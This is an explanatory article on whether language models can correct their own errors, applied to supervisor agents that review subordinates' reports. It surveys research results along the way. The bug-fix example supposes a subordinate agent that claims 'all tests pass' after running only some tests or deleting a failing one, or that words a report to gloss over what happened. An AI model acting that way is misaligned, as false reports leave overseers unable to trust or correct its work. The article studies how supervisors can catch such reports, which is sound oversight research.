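# Self-correction with and without outside evidence, and what it means for supervisor agents

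## Supervisor agents and two ways of correcting errors

A supervisor agent, also called an orchestrator or a manager, is an AI agent that assigns work to other AI agents and decides whether to accept what they return. Those agents are its subordinates, and each finishes by sending the supervisor a report, a message about what it did and found. These teams write software and carry out research, and a mistake the supervisor misses can end up in the finished product. The question of whether supervisors catch such mistakes extends an earlier one about single models. Researchers asked whether a language model can improve an answer just by looking at it again, or whether it needs outside evidence, such as a test result or a retrieved document, to find its mistakes.

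### How an agent hands out work

A language model is a program that continues the text it is given. It becomes an agent when a second program runs some of its output as commands, for example to search the web or edit a file, and feeds the results back to it. Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI company Anthropic define agents as systems whose models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", a definition that the software developer Simon Willison, in *Building effective agents*, praises for its clarity.

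Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop down formally. At step t the agent has a history h(t), which begins with the task. The model's decision rule π picks an action from that history, the environment E returns an observation, and the pair joins the history:

a(t) = π(h(t)), o(t) = E(a(t)), h(t+1) = h(t) followed by (a(t), o(t))

For a coding agent, the action might be a command to open a file and the observation the contents of that file.

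A supervisor runs the same loop, except that some of its actions start other agents. In the arrangement that Kim and colleagues call centralized, subordinates exchange messages only with the supervisor. The designer must decide how the supervisor combines the answers, whether it may overrule a subordinate, and when it stops. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) is a recent design of this type. At each decision point, its supervisor sends out workers, waits for them, or finishes. If a report reveals a gap or a disputed claim, the supervisor can order a narrower search or a verification step. Since something in a report has to prompt this extra step, a report that reads smoothly may never lead to one.

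*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) divides the exchange between supervisor and subordinate into a briefing leg, in which the supervisor hands over the task, and an accounting leg, in which the subordinate answers for its work. Developers take some care over the briefing leg. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, instructs supervisors to write a self-contained brief with background, constraints and acceptance criteria, and to delegate only where the subordinate can produce something that can be independently verified. The accounting leg is often much less developed.

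### What a supervisor may see

Suppose a supervisor tells a subordinate to fix a bug in some software. The software comes with tests, which are small programs that run parts of it and compare the results with what was expected. The subordinate reports that the bug is fixed and all tests pass. The supervisor must accept the work or send it back.

The report may be true, but a subordinate could also send the same four words after running three tests out of forty, running all forty before its last edit, or deleting the one test that kept failing. Lumbroso makes this point with an agent that says it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. One agent could send that sentence as a true account, and another could send it to gloss over what happened and head off questions. To tell them apart, a supervisor would need the actual changes to the file and the reason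 the newer version was the right one to keep.

A supervisor can look at the trajectory, the step-by-step record of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of models that grade agents, divides each step into a thought, a tool call and an observation. A supervisor can also look at the environment state, such as the files and databases after the agent has acted. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The agent may say at the end that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

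| What the supervisor has | In the bug-fix example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The sentence "fixed, all tests pass" | The subordinate wrote all of it |
| Trajectory | The log of edits, commands and test output | The subordinate wrote the messages and chose the commands; the tools produced the output |
| Environment state | The code as it now stands, on which the supervisor can run the tests | The subordinate's actions shaped it; its account of them plays no part |

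The last column matters because a subordinate that has misunderstood something tends to repeat the misunderstanding in whatever it writes. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) treat the trajectory and the environment state as separate channels of evidence, partly because the agent under audit writes some of its own trajectory. They note that removing the agent's commentary only partly helps, since the agent also chose which tool calls to make. For example, a log may contain genuine output from the tests the agent ran, but the agent may not have run the test that would have failed.

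Independent evidence is evidence that the subordinate neither wrote nor selected, so it can be right when the subordinate is wrong. A supervisor can get it by running the tests as they stood before the work began, or other tests that the subordinate could not change. The supervisor can't rely on the current tests, because if the subordinate deleted a failing test, the remaining ones will pass for the supervisor too. The supervisor also needs enough tests. As Anthropic describes it, SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, accepts a repair only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already passed.

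In practice, many supervisors start with the report alone. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for its agent-building kit, a subordinate's tool calls and their results stay inside the subordinate, and only the final message goes back to the agent that started it. This is deliberate, so that a subordinate can read dozens of files without filling the supervisor's limited working memory. But it also creates what *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes as an information boundary, where the supervisor doesn't see a subordinate's failed search unless the subordinate mentions it.

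In report-only review, the supervisor sees the report and nothing else about the work. In the notation of *trajectory-judge*, the verdict depends only on the request and the reply, so a fault that leaves the reply unchanged cannot change the verdict.

A supervisor can go further if it has the tools and makes the effort. In OpenAI's documentation for agent teams, the coordinating agent and its subordinates share one set of files, so the coordinator has a way to check the state of the environment. Developers can look up each subordinate's history afterwards. Anthropic's documentation includes sample code for two helpers that a main agent might call on. The code reviewer can read and search files but cannot run anything, while the test runner can execute commands. In the bug-fix example, the reviewer could judge the repair by reading it, and the test runner could find out whether it works.

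### Revising with and without outside evidence

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) breaks self-correction into an initial response, feedback on it, and a refined response. In these terms, the two ways of correcting errors differ in where the feedback comes from.

Intrinsic self-correction, a term from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), means that a model revises its answer with no information beyond the question and its own earlier output. A subordinate does this when it rereads its repair and asks itself whether it looks right. In externally grounded correction, the model revises its answer using a signal from outside itself, such as a test result, tool output or retrieved source. For example, a subordinate might run the tests, read the error message and edit the code again.

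In some experiments, the researchers use an oracle label, which is the known right answer, to tell the model when to stop revising. This procedure is not intrinsic, because the label carries information the model does not have. It also does not use outside evidence that a working system could collect. Huang and colleagues point out that someone who already has the right answer has little reason to ask a model for it, and Kamoi and colleagues class such set-ups as unrealistic. The label also makes the results look better than they should, because revision stops as soon as the answer is right, so the model cannot change a right answer to a wrong one.

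That chance matters a good deal, because a revision can end in four ways. It can turn a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one, and it can leave a right answer right or a wrong answer wrong (sometimes by swapping one wrong answer for another). Only the first two outcomes change the score. If a share p of the initial answers is right, and revision repairs a share r of the wrong ones and spoils a share s of the right ones, then

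change in accuracy = (1 − p) × r − p × s

If a model gets 90 out of 100 answers right, then fixes three of the ten wrong ones but changes five right ones to wrong, it ends with 88, fewer than if it had changed nothing. A better first attempt leaves fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil, so a strong model needs a reviewer that very rarely flags a right answer as wrong.

The same four outcomes apply when a supervisor reviews the work. If the supervisor accepts a broken repair, a wrong answer stays wrong. If it rejects a sound one, the subordinate may turn a right answer into a wrong one by rewriting it.

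A supervisor does not fit clearly into either of the two ways of correcting errors. Huang and colleagues count comments from another model as external feedback, while Kamoi and colleagues put correction by a different model in its own category. Under both classifications, a supervisor is more than a model rereading its own work. It is a verifier, meaning any program, model or agent that judges whether a piece of work is right, and it may know things that the subordinate does not. Under report-only review, though, it has less information about the work than the subordinate had, because the subordinate could at least see its own trajectory. An agent team can therefore easily have a second opinion without a second source of evidence.

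### From self-correction to the reviewing agent

Two papers in March 2023 raised hopes that models could correct themselves. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write a draft, comment on it, and revise it using the comments, for up to four rounds. The method needed no further training. It raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The largest gain was in writing dialogue, where the preference score for GPT-4's responses rose from 25.4 to 74.6.

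Mathematics was the exception, with a gain of at most 0.2 points on school word problems. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the feedback step, because in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback on its own solution was that everything looked good. When an outside source indicated that an answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5%. The paper that did much to popularise intrinsic correction thus already showed the contrast between the two ways of correcting errors.

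*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that try a task, fail, write themselves a note about what went wrong, and try again. An actor makes the attempt, an evaluator scores it, and a third component writes the note. The agents scored 91% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems on which GPT-4 alone had scored 80%.

The evaluator's signal differed between tasks, which later made the results easy to misread. On questions from HotPotQA, which draws on Wikipedia, the agent learned after each attempt whether its answer matched the correct one (an oracle label). On programming problems, the model wrote and ran up to six of its own tests. Shinn and colleagues also tried removing parts of the method on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60% of them, and the full method solved 68%. With the notes but no tests, the agent solved 52%.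 Shinn and colleagues attribute this drop to harmful edits, which the agent made because it could not tell without tests whether its code was already right. With tests but no notes, it solved 60%, the same as GPT-4 alone, so an outside signal was not sufficient on its own.

Tests that the model writes itself are an intermediate case, because the computer runs them but the model decides what to check. On HumanEval, only 1.4% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the figure was 16.3%, and the method scored slightly below GPT-4 alone. In the bug-fix example, "all tests pass" is much weaker evidence if the subordinate wrote the tests.

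Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues countered this optimism with evidence that accuracy on reasoning problems fell without the oracle labels. By then, researchers had begun to extend self-correction from one model to several. In multi-agent debate, also from 2023, copies of a model criticise one another's answers. Reflexion already had a separate evaluator role, and today's agent teams give that role to a separate agent, the "reviewer" or "manager". This agent is expected to catch errors, and Kim and colleagues accordingly describe a central supervisor as a validation bottleneck, where errors can be intercepted before they reach the combined result. However, teams with supervisors still let errors through.

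### The claim

The claim to test is that a supervisor catches errors only when it can check a subordinate's report against evidence the subordinate did not produce. If this is true of the bug example, a supervisor that sees only "fixed, all tests pass" will accept a false report about as readily as a true one, and access to the original tests would change this. A supervisor that reliably identified false reports from their wording, or from its own knowledge of the code, would be evidence against the claim. The claim does not imply that independent evidence is sufficient, since a supervisor that could run the tests may still not run them, or may misread the result.

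## Asking a model to correct its own reasoning

In the usual experiment on intrinsic self-correction, a model answers a question, and the researchers record the answer and send it back with an instruction such as "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." After the model writes a critique, the researchers give it the question, the first answer and the critique, and ask for a new answer. They can repeat the critique and revision for several rounds.

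Huang and colleagues give two examples from GPT-3.5. In one, Christina invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. The bags cost $2 each. The model allowed for the absent friends twice and answered $18. When told to find problems with its answer, it noticed the error and corrected the answer to $24. In the other example, Terry eats two yogurts a day, which are sold at four for $5, and the model correctly worked out that he spends $75 in 30 days. Given the same instruction, it reported a mistake that wasn't there and replaced the right answer with a wrong one. A compliant model may report a problem even when there is none, because the instruction implies that there is one.

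### The 2023 experiments

Huang and colleagues chose three question sets on which earlier papers had reported large gains. GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA has 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The HotpotQA sample has 100 questions that require combining several facts, and the models had to answer these from memory. GPT-3.5 answered every question in all three sets. To save money, the researchers gave GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Meta's Llama-2 only 200 randomly chosen questions from each of the two larger sets. Each model had up to two rounds of correction. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

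| Model and question set | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 | With oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
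| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | not tested |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |
| Llama-2, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

Without labels, no model ended above its starting score on any set. Some of the losses are small enough that they could be chance. On 200 questions, GPT-4's fall from 95.5% to 91.5% is a net loss of eight answers, and GPT-4-Turbo ended only three answers down on GSM8K and two down on CommonSenseQA. The drops for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA and for Llama-2 on both sets are too large to be chance.

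Huang and colleagues' explanation for the CommonSenseQA result is that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to reconsider pushes it towards one of them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed its answer, it was more likely to go from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

The wording of the request affected the size of the loss. Huang and colleagues tried three versions with GPT-4-Turbo, including one that told the model its answer "could be either correct or incorrect". With the best version, the model scored 91.0% on GSM8K and 83.5% on CommonSenseQA after two rounds, half a point below its first answers on both. The researchers conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was right. A good first prompt already gets about the best answer a model can give, and a request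 to review that answer adds no information about the problem.

### Why earlier results looked better

Oracle labels explain the gains in the last column of the table. They keep the model from changing right answers, and on multiple-choice questions they also let it improve its score by guessing. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options, so a program that picked at random among the options it had not yet tried would correct half of the wrong answers in two more attempts. Starting from GPT-3.5's 75.8%, it would reach 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached by criticising itself. A gain of this size is therefore weak evidence that the model understood what was wrong.

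Another flaw was comparing methods that used different numbers of model calls. Self-correction takes several calls, so a fair test gives a simpler method the same number. Huang and colleagues did this for multi-agent debate, using three copies of GPT-3.5 and the full GSM8K set, where the original experiment had used 100 questions. A single response scored 76.7%, and two rounds of debate, which take nine responses, scored 83.0%. A majority vote over nine separate responses, a method called self-consistency, scored 88.2%. Huang and colleagues describe debate as a roundabout way of voting. For a supervisor limited to nine calls, this suggests that nine separate attempts at a problem can work better than a debate among three agents.

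Some studies also started from a poor first prompt. One task in Self-Refine was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly require all of them. The feedback step then identified the missing ones, and coverage rose from 44.0% to 67.0%. This gain came from making the task clear. When Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% on the first attempt and fell to 75.1% after self-correction.

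Kamoi and colleagues applied similar tests to the wider literature up to May 2024. They asked whether each study gave the model information it wouldn't have in real use, and whether the first answer was the best the model could produce with the resources available. Self-Refine showed the model some examples with wrong labels before its first answer, but the examples for the correction step were sound.

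One survey found no major study in which a model, under fair conditions, corrected itself through prompting alone, except on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For instance, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback and after extra training on examples of correction, though many of the training methods needed more than 100,000 examples.

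The survey identifies feedback as the bottleneck in self-correction. Models can usually fix an answer when given a reliable critique, but they have trouble writing that critique themselves. This is a problem for supervisor agents, since feedback is most of what a supervisor contributes. Kamoi and colleagues also point out that most of the experiments with negative results used simple critique prompts, so better prompts might have improved the results somewhat.

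Part of the difficulty seems to depend on whose text the model is reading. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models respond to the same error in their own output and in text from someone else. They often corrected the error in the other text but not in their own. The rate of this "blind spot" was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average rate of 64.5% for 14 open models, and notes that adding "Wait" after the model's text cut the rate by 89.3%. The models evidently could correct these errors but did not start doing so on their own.

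A supervisor may have an advantage here, because a subordinate's report is someone else's text. But the errors in this experiment were visible in the text, whereas a false report of "fixed, all tests pass" contains no visible error.

### What reasoning models do inside one answer

Most models in these early experiments gave fairly short answers and reconsidered them only when asked. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write a long chain of reasoning before answering. Their developers train them by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to right answers. Their reasoning is full of phrases like "let me check" and "this approach might be wrong", and many people took this as a sign that the models had learned to correct themselves.

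Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often a model's checking changes its answer. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight 2025 open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on five sets of competition and other maths problems. A separate language model marked every line where a solution reached a candidate answer, and human checkers agreed with about 94% of a sample of these marks. Kang and colleagues counted everything after the first candidate as reflection, and recorded whether each later candidate matched the one before it and whether it was right.

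Over 90% of the reflections repeated the previous answer, right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the most accurate of the eight models, scored 89.1% with its first candidate answer and 90.6% with its final answer.

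The 90% figure makes reflection look worse than it is, because most first candidates were right and should have been confirmed. Qwen3-8B got 18.8% of its first candidates wrong and gained 3.5 points by reflecting, so on net it corrected just under a fifth of its errors. The two weakest models corrected about 7%. Reflection therefore helps these models somewhat, unlike the prompted reviews of 2023, but leaves most wrong answers uncorrected. A subordinate's statement that it has double-checked its reasoning is weak evidence that its answer is right, since it would usually have confirmed a wrong answer too.

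Models trained to reflect do much better, even though reflection corrects so little. To find out why, Kang and colleagues trained versions of two smaller models on solutions cut off after one candidate answer, two, and so on up to six. The versions trained on six candidates scored about four points higher than those trained on one. Nearly all of that gain (3.75 points) came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points from later reflection. Adding more examples of successful correction to the training data did not make the models better at correcting themselves.

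This method cannot detect a mistake that a model fixes before it reaches any answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers those earlier steps in four open-weight reasoning models, three of which Kang and colleagues had also studied. Long and colleagues used GPT-5 to separate "rechecks", where the model verifies a result it already has, from "rethinks", where it changes its approach. Between 85% and 95% of rechecks confirmed the earlier result. Long and colleagues were able to suppress many rechecks, which shortened the text by up to 20.3% without reducing accuracy. They did not suppress rethinks because they consider them important for redirecting a solution that has gone wrong, so some real correction may happen there.

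The same gap between checking and correcting appears in agents that can use tools. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents tried to verify their work more than 99% of the time, yet missed many of their own errors.

### When the first step is wrong

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, studied how a bad start affects a reasoning model's final answer. They sampled 64 solutions to each of 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, using Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's output). They cut each solution at the first "Alternatively", a word that often marks a change of approach, and had the model answer from the opening alone. They excluded problems that a model always or never solved. For the distilled model, final accuracy was 40% lower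 on average when the opening led to a wrong answer.

Hard problems produce both bad openings and bad endings, so this correlation could arise even if the opening had no influence. The gap was also present among the easier problems, at 33%, but a second experiment gives better evidence. Liao and colleagues took correct written solutions, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and changed the final number in the remaining text by 1 or 10. In one case, the altered text gave m = 100 and n = 13, then m + n = 103. They inserted the text as the model's own first step, added "Alternatively", and let the model continue.

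The distilled model reached the right answer 94.8% of the time with the unaltered text and 28.5% of the time with the altered number. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. The working above the false number was intact, and redoing one line of arithmetic would have exposed the mistake.

Liao and colleagues also built LaBoR, a benchmark of 53 competition problems, each with a faulty opening. Most of the eight open-weight models they tested lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points, or two to six problems, when continuing from the faulty opening. The researchers had selected for difficult openings by discarding any from which either of two smaller models recovered. The best performer, Qwen3-235B-A22B, solved 47.2% of the problems and did no worse with the faulty openings.

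That exception is a reason for caution about stronger models. Researchers can insert text into a model's reasoning, or read all of it, only if the model is open enough. When Liao and colleagues tried LaBoR on o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they had to put the faulty opening in the user's message instead, and the results did not follow the same pattern. This is not surprising given the blind-spot experiment, since the models were reading the error as someone else's text.

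### Knowing that something is wrong, but not what

*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) used an open-ended task instead of problems with a single right answer. Eight models, including o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to write trick questions of the kind psychologists use to test whether people stop to think. A well-known example gives the total price of a bat and a ball and the difference between their prices, and most people's first guess at the price of the ball is wrong. Each question had to have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it could not copy a known test question. Three language models graded the questions. Each tested model was then told which of its questions had failed, explained what had gone wrong, and tried again.

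The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. As with oracle labels, the score could not fall, because the graders sent back only the questions they had judged invalid. Simply asking for a replacement worked about as well as two of the three methods that used the model's own analysis, which suggests that much of the gain came from trying again.

When a second attempt failed, it broke the same rule as the first 85% of the time. Much of this repetition is expected, because a few kinds of failure were so common that chance alone would have produced about 75%. Still, if the models' explanations had guided the second attempt, the figure should have been below chance. Reasoning models gained no more than the others. In an agent team, a supervisor that rejects work without being able to say what is wrong with it may well get back work with the same fault.

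### Tests from 2026

The largest recent test supports a weaker conclusion than the claim in the 2023 paper's title that models cannot yet correct their own reasoning. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open-weight models, including reasoning models, revise their answers without outside evidence. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. On the last two sets, a few models became much more accurate.

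Llama-3.1-8B made the largest gain on GSM8K, from 17.4% to 43.0%, although revision also made 19.1% of its correct answers wrong. Its first score was very low for these problems, on which GPT-3.5 had scored 75.9% in 2023. The gain may therefore be partly due to a poor first attempt, as in the concept-writing task from Self-Refine.

Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model from Microsoft, started with much higher accuracy. On GSM8K, it corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 right answers wrong, ending with 1,216 right out of 1,319. Many of its solutions ran into a length limit, so it might have done better with a higher one. OLMo-3-7B failed in the opposite way, by leaving wrong answers unchanged. Zhang asked it to keep or change each answer, and the procedure kept all 1,301 answers it could read, although the model had only 533 right. About a third of the kept answers counted as "keep" by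 default, because the model made no explicit choice.

Zhang also gave 11 models five differently worded requests to revise the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it least, and wordings that pressed harder for a change changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. A supervisor that routinely tells its subordinates to recheck their work, without giving them anything specific to check, runs the same risk.

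Newer commercial models can also give up right answers under pressure. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, put 200 reasoning and maths questions to four leading models and followed each answer with a challenge such as "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!". Some models abandoned right answers while others kept them, and accuracy on the first answer did not explain the difference. However, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that unaided revision improved results, even with Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks where a model can check its answer against explicit rules.

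## Why self-correction works on some tasks and not others

Unaided revision tends to lower accuracy on questions about everyday knowledge and raise it on tasks where an answer has to satisfy explicit rules. Splitting correction into three steps helps explain the difference. A model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the mistake, and repair it, and it can be good at one step and bad at another. A subordinate agent rereading its bug fix, for example, has to realise that the code still fails, find the faulty line, and write a better one.

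### Detecting, locating and repairing

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. Each solution was labelled with its first wrong step. The mistakes were plain enough that, for four of the puzzles, people with no special expertise labelled them and agreed almost perfectly.

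Five models then had to name the first wrong step in each solution, or say that there was none. The best of them, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time. When the models wrote more about each step, they more often reported mistakes in solutions that had none.

To test whether PaLM 2 could repair a wrong answer, the researchers told it where the mistake was. They cut the solution just before the wrong step, had the model write a different step there, and let it finish. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Cutting at a random step instead corrected 5% to 22%. So on most of the puzzles, roughly half the gain came from trying again, and the rest from knowing where the mistake was.

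Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, studied all three steps on 500 of the harder problems from GSM8K. Three models attempted the problems, and Li kept only the wrong solutions. Each model had to say whether its solution was right. Separately, it had to correct the solution, first without help and then with a hint, which was the model's own guess about where the mistake was.

| Model | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Repaired without a hint | Repaired with its own hint |
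|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |

Claude 3 Haiku detected very few of its mistakes but corrected as many as GPT-3.5 did. This is possible because a model that works through a problem again may reach a different answer without having judged the first one wrong. GPT-3.5's 82% detection rate also doesn't show that it can tell wrong answers from right ones. Li tested only wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100%.

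The hints roughly halved the repair rate of the two weaker models. Li writes that they hurt all three, but DeepSeek went from 5 to 8 repairs out of 30, which is too few to show an effect either way. Li suggests that the hints may have been wrong, or may have made the model stick to its earlier reasoning. This fits with Tyen and colleagues' result, since their model was given the true location of the error.

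Models can write unhelpful hints even when they know the right answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave eight small models their own wrong solutions and the right answers, and asked for hints that did not give the answers away. When the models tried again with these hints, accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average. Longer hints went with smaller gains, and many were too general or made no sense.

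Models locate their mistakes more easily when they write their reasoning in separate steps. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models write one complete step at a time. When told that their answer was wrong, the models had to choose a point to restart from. They chose a point with no earlier mistake 60–80% of the time, compared with 30–45% when they had written ordinary prose. Three stronger models judged where the first mistake was. Restarting from a point with no earlier mistake made a right answer two to four times as likely. But these models were reliably told that their answers were wrong, and a model working alone doesn't have that information.

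### When revision pays

Skill at repair is not enough if revision also spoils right answers. In the earlier formula for the change in accuracy, p is the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers repaired, and s the share of right answers spoiled. Revision pays only if the repairs, (1 − p) × r, outnumber the spoiled answers, p × s, which means that

r / s > p / (1 − p)

The right-hand side rises steeply with the accuracy of the first answers, from 3 at 75% to 19 at 95% (Reitich, 2026, *Correction and Corruption*). The last column of the table shows how much spoiling of correct answers would cancel the gain from repairing every wrong one.

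| First answers right | r must be more than this many times s | Value of s that cancels perfect repair |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100% |
| 75% | 3 | 33% |
| 90% | 9 | 11% |
| 95% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 1.0% |

Tyen and colleagues report that, on the puzzle about swapped objects, PaLM 2 corrected 43.9% of its wrong answers and made 6.7% of its right ones wrong. These rates would raise one model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower another's from 99% to 92.8%. The 6.7% comes from just three answers out of 45, so the figures are only an illustration, but they show how the same reviewer can help a weak model and harm a strong one.

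The same condition applies to a supervisor. If its subordinates are right 95% of the time, asking them to recheck their work raises accuracy only if the share of bad work they fix is more than 19 times the share of good work they ruin.

Both r and s depend on detection. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) writes each as a product because each involves two steps. A model repairs a wrong answer by flagging it and then fixing it, and spoils a right answer by flagging it and then damaging it. Better detection therefore means flagging more wrong answers without flagging more right ones.

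Samanta and colleagues' models often misjudged their own answers, flagging 68% of the wrong ones but also 33% of the right ones. Revision corrected 6.2% of all the wrong answers and made 10.9% of all the right ones wrong. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only if fewer than about 36% of a model's first answers are right. The researchers then had each model check its answer nine times and revise only if all nine checks found a fault. This reduced false alarms to 5%, but the models caught only 35% of the wrong answers, and the break-even accuracy barely changed, to 37%.

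A simpler safeguard worked better. The system went back to the first answer if the model judged its answer wrong but could not find a mistake, or if it ran out of attempts. With this rule, revision raised accuracy overall. A supervisor could similarly keep the original work whenever it cannot point to a specific fault.

The two rates also depend on which model is advising which. In one of Reitich's experiments, a model solved 500 arithmetic problems after reading another model's worked solutions. Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4% after it read solutions by the weaker Mistral, while Mistral's rose from 34.6% to 85.2% after it read Llama's. Feedback from a supervisor that is worse at the task than its subordinate could also lower the subordinate's accuracy.

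Some gains from self-correction come only from reformatting the answer. *The Calibration Floor* warns that a small model may give the right answer in a format that the grading program can't read, then put it in the proper format when asked to revise. This raises the score without improving the reasoning.

### Two tasks compared

Stav and colleagues report enough detail to apply the formula to particular tasks, including SAT (satisfiability) and the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a mixed collection of difficult reasoning questions. A SAT puzzle is a list of conditions, such as "x1 is true or x2 is false", and solving it means finding values for all the variables that meet every condition.

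| | DeepSeek V3.1 on SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 on BBEH multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 184 of 234 (78.6%) | 140 of 400 (35.0%) |
| Wrong answers repaired | 34 of 50 | 51 of 260 |
| Right answers spoiled | 1 of 184 | 53 of 140 |
| Right after revision | 217 (92.7%) | 138 (34.5%) |
| r / s | 125 | 0.52 |
| r / s needed to break even | 3.7 | 0.54 |

On SAT, DeepSeek repaired 14.5% of the whole set and spoiled 0.4%, putting it far above the break-even ratio. Claude Haiku repaired nearly as large a share of the BBEH questions, 12.75%, but spoiled 13.25%. Haiku started with so many wrong answers that break-even should have been easy to reach, but it fell just short.

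The difference comes largely from the task. On SAT, revision raised Claude Haiku's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% without making any right answers wrong, and raised Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. At 97% the break-even ratio is 32, so a model has to fix wrong answers at 32 times the rate it spoils right ones to avoid losing accuracy. Even a model that strong can gain from revision if it leaves its right answers alone.

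Part of the SAT gain may have come from the prompt. Stav and colleagues first told the models only what counted as meeting a condition, then told them to go through the conditions one by one when revising. They also did not compare revision with sampling several fresh answers, so some of the gain may have come from the extra computation.

Researchers tested whether checkable tasks benefit more from revision, using the 23 question types in BBEH. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored each type from 1 to 100 for how easy its answers are to verify. The rank correlation between this score and the average gain from revision was 0.65, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly. Movie recommendation scored 8 for checkability and lost 4.3 points after revision, while word sorting scored 74 and gained 7.9.

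Checkability clearly matters, but it does not alone determine how much a task gains from self-correction. Logic puzzles of the "who owns the zebra" kind scored only 36 for checkability but gained the most, at 16.2 points. A bracket-matching task had the highest score, 83, but gained only 3.1 points. Questions that needed more reasoning also gained more, with a correlation of 0.54. The link between checkability and gains also varied between models. It was strongest for Claude Haiku 4.5, at 0.68, and too weak to distinguish from chance for Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large.

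### Answers that carry their own evidence

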